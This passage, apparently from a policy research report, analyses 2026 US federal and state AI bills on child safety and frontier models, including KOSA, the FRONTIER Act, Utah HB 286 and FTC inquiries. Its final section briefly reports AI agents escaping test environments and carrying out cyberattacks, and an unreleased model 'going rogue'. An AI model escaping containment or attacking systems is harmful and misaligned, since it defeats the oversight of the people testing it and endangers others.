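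Senator Marsha Blackburn led the work on the text. Like her failed 2025 deal with Ted Cruz, the package offered her protection for children and artists, but through federal laws rather than a doubtful exception for state laws. When she abandoned the 2025 deal, she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed KOSA and an online privacy law. The new package would have met the first of those two conditions.

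It is less clear how many state laws she was prepared to give up. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes preemption of "some subject area state AI laws", which is narrower than a general block on state AI regulation and fits her office's assurance that the deal would not override everything. Neither report mentions a federal frontier law as part of the deal. If the deal preempted SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, it would have given up state oversight of frontier AI in exchange for KOSA, without any federal oversight to replace it.

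Free-speech groups objected to the package. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who has long worked with Blackburn on KOSA, said at a press conference in late June that Congress had to "prevent the White House from forming an alliance with Big Tech".

Blackburn may not have needed the White House to get KOSA through the Senate, since the bill had 76 co-sponsors and ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes. The administration could be more useful in the House, where Republican leaders preferred a weaker bill, and Trump would have to sign whatever passed.

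The trade had not become law by early December. KOSA instead went through the Senate Commerce Committee in August with other children's bills, after the House had passed its own version.

### The KIDS Act and KOSA

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first full House vote on children's online safety. The bill would block private messaging for children under 13, require age checks on pornographic sites and add safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots.

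It contains a version of KOSA without the Senate bill's duty of care. The Senate bill would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent a range of harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version would require only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms, which includes threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling.

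If a platform's algorithm kept sending extreme dieting videos to a 14-year-old who developed an eating disorder, a regulator could ask under the Senate bill whether the platform had taken reasonable care to prevent that harm. The House bill's main requirement covers only a list of harms that omits eating disorders, so the platform could comply with it without having any policy on them.

The two chambers also disagreed over state laws. In March the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted along party lines for a version of the KIDS Act that would have preempted more state laws. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to let states pass stricter laws. "The KIDS Act is a floor, not the ceiling," Pallone told the House, as quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). He said states could even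 adopt their own duty of care.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who had fought the moratorium, argued that social media companies could use the House bill to get lawsuits against them thrown out, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, also warned that the bill would shield companies in court. But 15 children's and medical groups supported it, so child-safety advocates were divided over how much to concede for a federal law.

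Their dispute shows that, despite the December order's promise, Congress can still preempt state child-safety laws by passing a weak federal law on the same subject. The House's first version moved toward doing so, and Democrats had to bargain to reverse that.

Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before it passed (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate version, which includes a duty of care (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It was one of four proposals, also covering chatbots, that the committee advanced that day (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

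KOSA and the KIDS Act matter to frontier oversight mainly because Congress might accept preemption to get them. Neither is a frontier law, and neither would give anyone the power to inspect a frontier model. If KOSA passed by itself, the White House could no longer offer it in exchange for preemption. Frontier advocates therefore have a reason to want KOSA to pass soon and alone, even though it does nothing about catastrophic risk.

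### Frontier bills in the House

On June 4, six days before the report of the White House's offer, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists no rules on child safety and mentions children only in the sections on education.

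For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, probably including most chatbot laws, but it had no exception for children.

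Several opponents nevertheless made child safety part of their case. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft would give up present and future state laws that protect children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public Citizen made the same complaint in the title of its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said existing state laws did far more on subjects such as child safety.

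Haworth exaggerated. A rule that a chatbot must refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line would probably have survived, because it governs how a company deploys its chatbot. Her phrase "for nothing in return" also leaves out the frontier rules. But her concern was reasonable for laws that require companies to test a model for risks to children before release. These are the child-safety rules most similar to frontier oversight, and they were the most at risk because a company could call such a test part of development.

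Charlie Bullock of LawAI had helped find the flaw in the 2025 carve-out. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance.

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It is narrower about state laws and in some ways tougher on companies. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Unlike SB 53, the bill would require these developers to let a licensed outside organization judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

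The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million for each day of each violation.

In exchange, states would lose their frontier laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as examples. A state might still argue that a law already in force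 is not "new".

The same section protects state laws on harm to minors, including rules about sexual content, self-harm, age verification and parental controls. No other part of the bill deals with children, and the bill creates no child-safety rules of its own.

### How the exception for minors would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could use a law like House Bill 286 to require a developer to publish a child protection plan and follow it, but could not enforce the bill's requirement for a catastrophic-risk plan. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because whistleblowing is not among the three areas the federal bill would take over.

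The line would also block one way for child-safety laws to lead to frontier oversight. A state could keep independent evaluators for children's chatbots but could not extend their work to biological weapons. Auditors could still train under child-safety laws, and Congress could still use those laws as models for frontier oversight, but states no longer could.

The bill could override state protections for adults that it would preserve for minors. Its definition of incident reporting includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation" and does not expressly limit this to catastrophic dangers. Suppose a state requires OpenAI to report every death that follows a failure of ChatGPT's suicide safeguards. The exception for minors would protect the rule when the user is 16, but OpenAI could argue that federal law overrides it when the user is 30. The state would reply that it is regulating how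 companies deploy chatbots. The bill also allows this, but only if the state puts no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's evaluation or release.

The timing is also a problem. The July text gives large developers up to a year after enactment to publish a safety framework, but does not delay its override of state laws. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework requirement months before a federal one took its place. The override has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have expired after three years.

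### Did sparing child safety divide the opposition?

At least one opponent, the consumer group Public Knowledge, changed sides after the rewrite. It had opposed the June draft because its preemption of state law was too broad, but it came to support the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Trahan's office attributes the group's support to the narrower preemption, which leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states.

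This is roughly what frontier advocates should expect if other groups' objections had been protecting state frontier laws. Once the sponsors had met those objections, frontier laws were almost the only ones left for the bill to override. But this evidence covers only one group, Public Knowledge, and the account comes from the bill's sponsor. Besides child safety, Public Knowledge had also objected that the draft would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. It says it supports the bill because frontier models need binding rules, so it did not simply abandon frontier oversight once its child-safety concerns were met.

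Some frontier advocates continued to object. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The new bill was weaker on this point than the June draft, which had protected whistleblowers.

The White House's offer would have traded state AI laws for federal laws on children and likenesses, while the FRONTIER Act would trade state laws on frontier AI for a stronger federal one. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept the FRONTIER Act's trade if they trust the Commerce Department to enforce it. If they don't, it helps that state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue over violations.

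### The Senate's own frontier bill

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would put a duty of care on frontier developers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published the text, so it was impossible to tell whether it would spare child-safety laws.

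The negotiators were Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts.

A duty of care is also the part of KOSA that senators fought hardest to keep, and Cruz's committee had approved KOSA five weeks before the report of the frontier draft. These facts do not establish that child safety supplied the legal idea, as the claim about precedents predicts it would. California's SB 1047 had proposed a duty to prevent catastrophes in 2024, and none of the negotiators is reported to have cited KOSA.

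KOSA's influence may be more practical. Senators who have just defended a duty of care against industry lobbyists will find it harder to call the concept unworkable for AI companies, though the lobbyists have also had practice arguing against it. An industry source told Roll Call that companies prefer the House's "reasonable" standard because they know it better. Critics also argue that KOSA's duty would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, but that objection has less force against a duty to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon.

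The three frontier proposals would treat state laws differently, but none contains its own child-safety rules, judging by the terms that are public.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main federal rules | State frontier laws | State child-safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Overridden for three years | No express exception; laws on use and deployment survive |
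| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency power to suspend a model | Overridden with no end date | Expressly protected |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, power to block a release | Overridden; details unpublished | Unpublished |

Blackburn has come closer to combining the subjects. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* defines frontier models and proposes that AI developers owe a duty of care to their users, adults as well as children. But that duty would not clearly protect someone who had never used the model but was killed in an attack planned with its help.

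### Competition for committee time

Child-safety and frontier bills depend largely on the same two committees. House Energy and Commerce, which includes Trahan, wrote the KIDS Act. Senate Commerce approved KOSA, and its chairman, Cruz, is also negotiating the frontier bill. Cruz introduced his own chatbot bill in April. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, went through the Senate Judiciary Committee, so it did not directly take up the Senate Commerce Committee's time.

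Sponsors overlap less in the House. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) lists six sponsors for the frontier bill, three from each party. Neither Guthrie nor Pallone, the leaders who decided to give the KIDS Act a quick vote, is among them.

The best evidence that child safety took time from frontier oversight is a canceled markup, a session at which a committee amends and votes on bills. Cruz had scheduled it for before the August recess, but Stan reports that he called it off and said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. The committee approved KOSA on August 5, and in September Cruz said only that the committee might hold an AI markup.

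This is a case of displacement, but probably a small one. The senators were still arguing in September over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests, so an earlier markup might have produced a weak bill or none. A chairman who is not ready to vote also has an incentive to give a popular excuse. But the episode does show that Cruz put children first when both subjects needed the committee's attention before the recess.

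The House worked on child safety and frontier AI at the same time. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft less than four weeks before the KIDS Act passed, and introduced the FRONTIER Act less than four weeks after. The KIDS Act got much further, but it combined bills that committee members had worked on for years, so its success doesn't show that it slowed the FRONTIER Act.

Bullock traces the new interest in frontier bills to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national-security risks of AI began to treat them differently, and in early June Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Congress was already working on child safety, but it took up catastrophic risk because the danger had become easier to see, not because of that work.

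### What Democratic control could change

By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. The KIDS Act had passed only the House, and KOSA had not moved beyond the Senate. Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

Time was short because bills that have not passed both chambers expire when a Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees and both chambers have to start over. Even a delay of a few months, like the one after Cruz's canceled markup, therefore lowers a bill's chance of passing.

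Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Cruz would then lose his chairmanship, and Cantwell and Pallone, the senior Democrats on their committees, would be in line to lead them. Both have resisted broad limits on state laws. They disagreed about the KIDS Act, but Pallone defended it by saying it left states free to go further. A Democratic Congress should therefore be less willing to trade away state laws to pass KOSA.

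Congress could still preempt state frontier laws. Trahan and Klobuchar, both Democrats, have worked on bills that would replace those laws with federal rules. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. KOSA's 76 co-sponsors would be enough in the Senate if they all voted to override, but no frontier bill has shown comparable support. The White House might therefore have to accept a child-safety law without preemption, but it could insist that any frontier law include it.

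## State legislatures: combined bills and chatbot bills

State legislatures come closer to a natural experiment than Congress does, because dozens of them took up AI at about the same time. Some passed both a chatbot law and a frontier law, some passed only one, and a few tried to combine the two in a single bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* lists combined bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah in 2026.

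### Utah passed neither bill

Utah's House Bill 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, paired a plan for catastrophic risks with a child protection plan. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also have banned frontier developers of any size from making misleading statements about either kind of risk, although the state could have fined only the large ones. Every year from November 2027, the state office that collected incident reports would have sent legislators a summary and recommended changes to the law.

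A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27, 2026, according to the chairman's report to the House (Hawkins, 2026). The Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills, reports that the bill reached the House floor on February 5. The House then "circled" the bill, which puts it on hold, and never voted on it.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the February 12 memo that called the bill "unfixable", is one sentence long and gives only one reason, that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials had also been privately urging Fiefia to drop the bill. One of them told him that nothing he could do would make the official happy, according to a source quoted by Axios. Fiefia therefore could not find out whether the half of the bill on children would have survived if he had cut the half on catastrophes.

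House Speaker Mike Schultz gave a fuller reason, saying he could understand the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). The bill placed requirements only on developers, not the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. But weapons and cyberattacks are national-security subjects, so Schultz had a point if he meant that the federal government should handle them. If that was the real objection, the bill's child-safety provisions failed because they were combined with provisions on catastrophic risk.

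Schultz added that the House would "for sure" move ahead with Fiefia's other bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act (House Bill 438), and would keep studying HB 286. HB 286 had cleared its committee before Fiefia introduced HB 438, and it stalled because of opposition, not because the House ran out of time. That is evidence against displacement, even though House leaders advanced the popular bill and put off the harder one.

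The chatbot bill also failed. The House passed it 68 to 1 on February 20. Its Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader who had received the White House memo. He predicted in KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* that the Senate would probably support the bill because it focused on consumer protection. The Senate voted it down 12 to 15 on March 5, three votes short of passage according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

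The next day, the last of the session, the Senate formally notified the House of the rejection (Flowers, 2026), and the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed. The House never sent HB 286 to the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died there.

HB 438 had become narrower by the time it failed. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the original would have required companies to allow independent evaluation of their safety protocols and report publicly on how well the protocols worked. According to the Better Utah Institute's summary, the final version included crisis referrals, reminders for minors every three hours, parental controls and limits on data, and left broader safety standards to a state study. The summary doesn't mention independent evaluation. Utah's senators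 therefore rejected even fairly narrow product rules. The White House memo dealt only with HB 286, so it doesn't obviously explain this second defeat.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary on June 23, 69.5% to 30.5%, and he is now senator-elect. Voters may have had many reasons for choosing him. In September, Governor Spencer Cox called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to a Salt Lake Tribune headline that appears alongside Banta (2026), *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*. HB 286 included both measures.

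### Tennessee's combined bill got further

Tennessee's Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act had almost the same design as Utah's bill. Fifteen of its 16 sponsors were Republicans. The House passed it 94 to 0 on April 16 (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). But the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and BillTrack50 (2026) marks the bill as dead on April 24.

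The White House seems to have been more flexible on Tennessee's bill. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which had also lobbied for Utah's bill, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the Tennessee bill and that legislators had incorporated its feedback. Doris also argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions for child safety. StateScoop reported both claims in *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) but could not establish which amendments came from the White House.

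Utah's "unfixable" bill already contained most of the limits that StateScoop describes. The Utah and Tennessee bills both applied their main duties only to companies with more than about $500 million in revenue and covered only chatbots with at least a million monthly users. Both made allowances for academic research and let the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Tennessee's bill also excluded some chatbots, such as those in video games and customer service. If Doris was right about the review, the text of the bills had little to do with why they were treated differently.

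Tennessee offers the best evidence that child safety can help a frontier bill in a Republican state. The three states with full frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic legislatures. Tennessee's Republican-controlled House voted unanimously for a bill that both protected children and required companies to plan for catastrophes. The vote doesn't show whether a bill on catastrophes alone would have done worse, because the House never considered one. The combined bill did not get through the Senate, even with its child-protection provisions.

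### Illinois dropped the half on children

Illinois legislators had a choice between a combined bill and a frontier-only bill in the same session. House Bill 4705, by Representative Daniel Didech, would have set rules on catastrophic risk and also required a child protection plan and reports of incidents involving children. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of it, then switched to Senate Bill 315, which has no child-safety provisions.

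Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, attributes the switch to "recommendations and red lines" that came up in talks with interested parties, but doesn't say whose they were. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the talks and supported SB 315. Anthropic had also supported the combined House bill.

SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 in May (Capitol News Illinois, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The House, where Didech sponsored the bill, approved it unanimously (Daily Herald, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

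In this case, the frontier rules became law after their sponsor separated them from child safety. Supporters could also argue for the rules on their own merits. Scott Wisor, also of the Secure AI Project, testified that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

The Illinois law is tougher than California's SB 53 because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Startups objected to the cost, and the trade group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators answered some of the criticism by defining who could be an auditor and what an audit had to include, but they kept the requirement. The law shows that at least one legislature will accept audits for catastrophic risk, even though California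 brought them back only for child safety.

Illinois also had a separate companion-chatbot bill, SB 316. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ellman advances AI companion safety bill to protect youth and vulnerable users* describes its progress in the Senate. But *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), published on September 1, does not include Illinois among the states with such laws. Illinois, a large state, therefore passed a frontier law first, even though chatbot bills are supposed to be easier to pass.

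### Connecticut and Nebraska

Connecticut did put both subjects into one law, Senate Bill 5. It requires frontier developers to let employees report risks anonymously and to keep company leaders informed about how those reports are handled. It also forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could engage in certain harmful interactions.

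SB 5 is weak evidence that child safety helped pass the frontier rules. The bill is a broad compromise that also covers automated hiring decisions, workforce training and a program for testing new AI products. Legislators and Governor Ned Lamont reached it after three years of debate, according to *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026). The frontier rules are also modest. The article describes protections for whistleblowers, but not the required safety plans and incident reports that make up most of SB 53.

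Events in Nebraska fit the displacement story better. In January, two senators introduced a combined bill, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026). In April, Nebraska enacted a separate chatbot law, becoming the fourth state to pass one that year (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026)). The combined bill appears to have stalled. Legislators may have thought the chatbot law dealt with the part they cared about. They may equally have disliked the frontier part from the start, or wanted to avoid the opposition Utah had met two months earlier.

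### California and New York passed separate laws

In 2025 California passed separate laws on catastrophic AI risk (SB 53) and companion chatbots (SB 243). Governor Newsom vetoed a third bill, AB 1064, which would have put stricter limits than SB 243 on chatbots for minors. He wrote in his veto message that its restrictions were so broad that they might end up barring minors from these products altogether.

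In 2025, California's frontier AI bill, SB 53, and two child-safety bills, SB 243 and AB 1064, all lost their audit requirements, AB 1064 when legislators narrowed it to companion chatbots. If California had traded frontier oversight for child safety that year, the child-safety bills should have kept their audits while SB 53 lost them. A general reluctance to require audits is therefore a better explanation. Frontier and child-safety bills diverged on audits only in 2026, with Adam's Law.

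New York also enacted both kinds of law in 2025, a companion-chatbot law and the RAISE Act on frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists the companion-chatbot law among five chatbot-specific state laws from that year. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators later make it nearly identical to California's law, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (2026). She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026. They limited the category of "large frontier developer" to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

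The RAISE Act became weaker because of pressure from California's example, not from a rival bill about children. New York then added more child-safety rules in its next budget, and now requires social media, gaming and messaging platforms to switch off minors' access to AI companions by default.

The table shows where these seven states stood on September 1, 2026.

| State | Combined bill | Frontier law | Companion-chatbot law |
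|---|---|---|---|
| California | None of the main bills | Yes (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| New York | None of the main bills | Yes (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| Illinois | Senate sponsor switched to a frontier-only bill | Yes (2026) | No |
| Connecticut | Passed as part of a broad AI law | Whistleblower rules only | Yes (2026) |
| Nebraska | Apparently stalled | No | Yes (2026) |
| Tennessee | Passed the House, died in the Senate | No | No |
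| Utah | Never got a floor vote | No | No |

Utah, Tennessee and Illinois do regulate chatbots that offer mental health care, but those laws are separate from the ones on companions.

### How many bills of each kind

Chatbot bills far outnumber frontier bills. Legislators in 27 states filed 78 chatbot bills in the first weeks of 2026, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later counted nearly 126 in 37 states. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) gives a total of 464 bills since 2025, but that total includes bills on other subjects, such as AI in health care.

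For frontier models, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name eight bills in six states early in 2026. Half of the eight also contained child-safety rules.

The gap is smaller among enacted laws. In 2025, five states enacted chatbot laws and two enacted frontier laws. By September 2026, Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states with companion-chatbot laws, ten of them new that year. Illinois was the only state to add a full frontier law in 2026, unless Connecticut's whistleblower rules count as one.

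States with chatbot bills and states with frontier bills may have been about equally likely to enact a law on the subject. Ten of the 37 states with chatbot bills (27%) enacted a companion-chatbot law, and one of the six states with frontier bills (17%) enacted a frontier law. Counting Connecticut raises the frontier figure to two of seven (29%). The comparison is rough because the frontier list dates from early in the year and one more law would change the frontier rate a lot. Still, the main difference seems to be how many states take up each subject, rather than how often those states enact a law.

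Frontier bills also did well once they came to a vote, with lopsided votes in their favor in Illinois and Tennessee. Utah's chatbot bill passed one chamber almost unanimously and lost in the other. So there is little sign that legislators find it hard to vote for a frontier bill, but getting one introduced and onto the floor is harder.

### Displacement or just easier bills?

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols", but they don't show that chatbot bills displaced frontier bills. Their evidence is the number of chatbot bills, and they describe no frontier bill that failed because of one. Legislators could have written 126 chatbot bills without ever considering a frontier bill.

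The gap has simpler explanations. Chatbot bills have identifiable victims, and Washington State Representative Lisa Callan defended hers by saying that "lives are being lost, so we have to act". The bills also appeal to both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of those that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked, and Republicans 46%. The president promised to spare child-safety laws in his December 2025 order, but Republicans learned from Utah's experience that a frontier bill could bring a call from the White House. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies write some of the chatbot bills themselves, so the total isn't a pure measure of public demand either.

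States also have less reason to copy a frontier law than a chatbot law, which may protect only children in the state that passes it. People in Ohio can read the safety framework that SB 53 makes OpenAI publish, so a second identical law would add little except another enforcer. OpenAI said in support of SB 315 that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". Three laws in large states could therefore provide much of the oversight that fifty would, and counting laws makes frontier oversight look weaker than it is.

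A simple comparison across states is evidence against the idea that chatbot laws displace frontier laws. Of the 12 states with companion-chatbot laws, two also have a full frontier law, or three counting Connecticut. Of the other 38 states, only Illinois has one. If chatbot laws used up a legislature's interest in AI, frontier laws should be rarer in states with chatbot laws. This comparison isn't conclusive, because legislatures inclined to regulate technology will tend to pass both. It also can't show whether California would have passed a stronger SB 53 if it had not been working on chatbots.

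A better test would compare states that barely passed a chatbot bill with states that barely rejected one. These states should be similarly willing to regulate, so any difference in what they do next is more likely to come from the chatbot law. Researchers could check whether a frontier bill gets a hearing or a vote in the following session. If chatbot laws displace frontier bills, this should happen less often in the states that passed one. If chatbot bills are merely easier to pass, there should be no difference. If they build support and expertise, frontier bills should get hearings or votes more often in those states.

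One session would not supply enough cases. Only about one state in eight had a frontier bill in early 2026, so we would expect one or two of the ten states with new chatbot laws to have one by chance. Researchers would have more data if they used the records of individual legislators. They could test whether sponsors of chatbot bills are more or less likely to go on to sponsor a frontier bill than colleagues from the same party and state. They could also check committee schedules to see whether a frontier bill lost its slot to a chatbot bill or was never scheduled.

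Comparing Utah and Nebraska in 2027 will be a small version of the test. Both are conservative states where a combined bill failed in 2026, but Nebraska has a new chatbot law and Utah fell three votes short of one. If chatbot laws displace work on frontier AI, Utah's legislators should return to frontier AI sooner than Nebraska's. They may do so even without displacement, because Fiefia will be in the Senate and the governor has asked for similar rules.

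Federal law could also make the comparison unreliable. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would block the core of a bill like HB 286, though Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Trahan's November summary describes leaving more protective state laws in place.

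## Do the FTC and state attorneys general gain powers that frontier oversight can use?

The FTC and state attorneys general can already sue companies under existing law for deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, and since 2025 they have increasingly used these powers against chatbot makers. If this work makes them better at investigating frontier developers over catastrophic risk, child-safety campaigns will have helped frontier oversight even in states that never pass a frontier AI law.

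### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC opened a 6(b) study of what companies do to protect children who use chatbots as companions. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. An official of each company must swear to the answers.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the companies 45 days to answer and required information going back to January 2022. Each company had to report monthly revenue and profit from every companion product, broken down by users' age, and explain any link it had drawn between revenue and the time people spend chatting. It also had to produce its plans for making users chat longer or more often.

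The questions about testing matter more for frontier oversight. Companies had to describe how they looked for negative effects before releasing each version, what thresholds they applied, and which safeguards they rejected and why. They also had to give the job title of whoever approved the release and answer similar questions about monitoring afterward. A company that had developed the underlying model had to explain how it trained, audited and red-teamed (attacked to find weaknesses) that model. OpenAI's answers could therefore cover the testing of the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT.

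SB 53 gives California less than the FTC can get, since it has a developer publish its own account of its safety procedures, while the FTC can demand internal documents that show how the company made its decisions. The FTC could also use a 6(b) order to ask frontier developers how they test whether their models give help with weapons, and would need only a vote of its commissioners to do so. But it had this power long before the chatbot campaign. In January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders about investments in AI developers to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and it published a staff report a year later.

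The chatbot study has taken longer. In June 2026, about eight months after the original deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that data was arriving. He expected to publish the report in 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years, and that he had chosen only a few companies so that this one would finish sooner. He also wanted to understand the market before "hitting them with enforcement actions". By December 2026, the study had produced no public report and, as far as is known, no lawsuit.

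Some senators want the FTC to look at more groups of users. In February, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Senate's Aging Committee, wrote to Ferguson about the effects of chatbots on older adults and people with disabilities. In March, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) sent a letter about chatbots in toys. Both requests would widen the FTC's work on consumer harm without moving it toward catastrophic risk.

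### The FTC investigates escaped agents

A second FTC investigation, which began in the summer of 2026, comes much closer to frontier oversight. On September 30 the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

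On October 14 the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also planned to make top executives testify.

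The incidents are close to what frontier advocates call loss of control, and some involved models the companies had not released. A consumer-protection agency is therefore already investigating frontier developers over the kind of danger that frontier laws address, under the same authority it would use against a harmful chatbot.

There is little sign that child-safety work led to this investigation, and Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the FTC's chatbot study. According to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, the FTC opened the investigation before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident can't have been the original reason. The chatbot study may have helped with OpenAI, because the FTC could already have had sworn descriptions of how the company tests and approves its products. In the chatbot order, the FTC told companies to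 identify any earlier FTC demand they had answered on the same subject, so its staff do plan to reuse such material.

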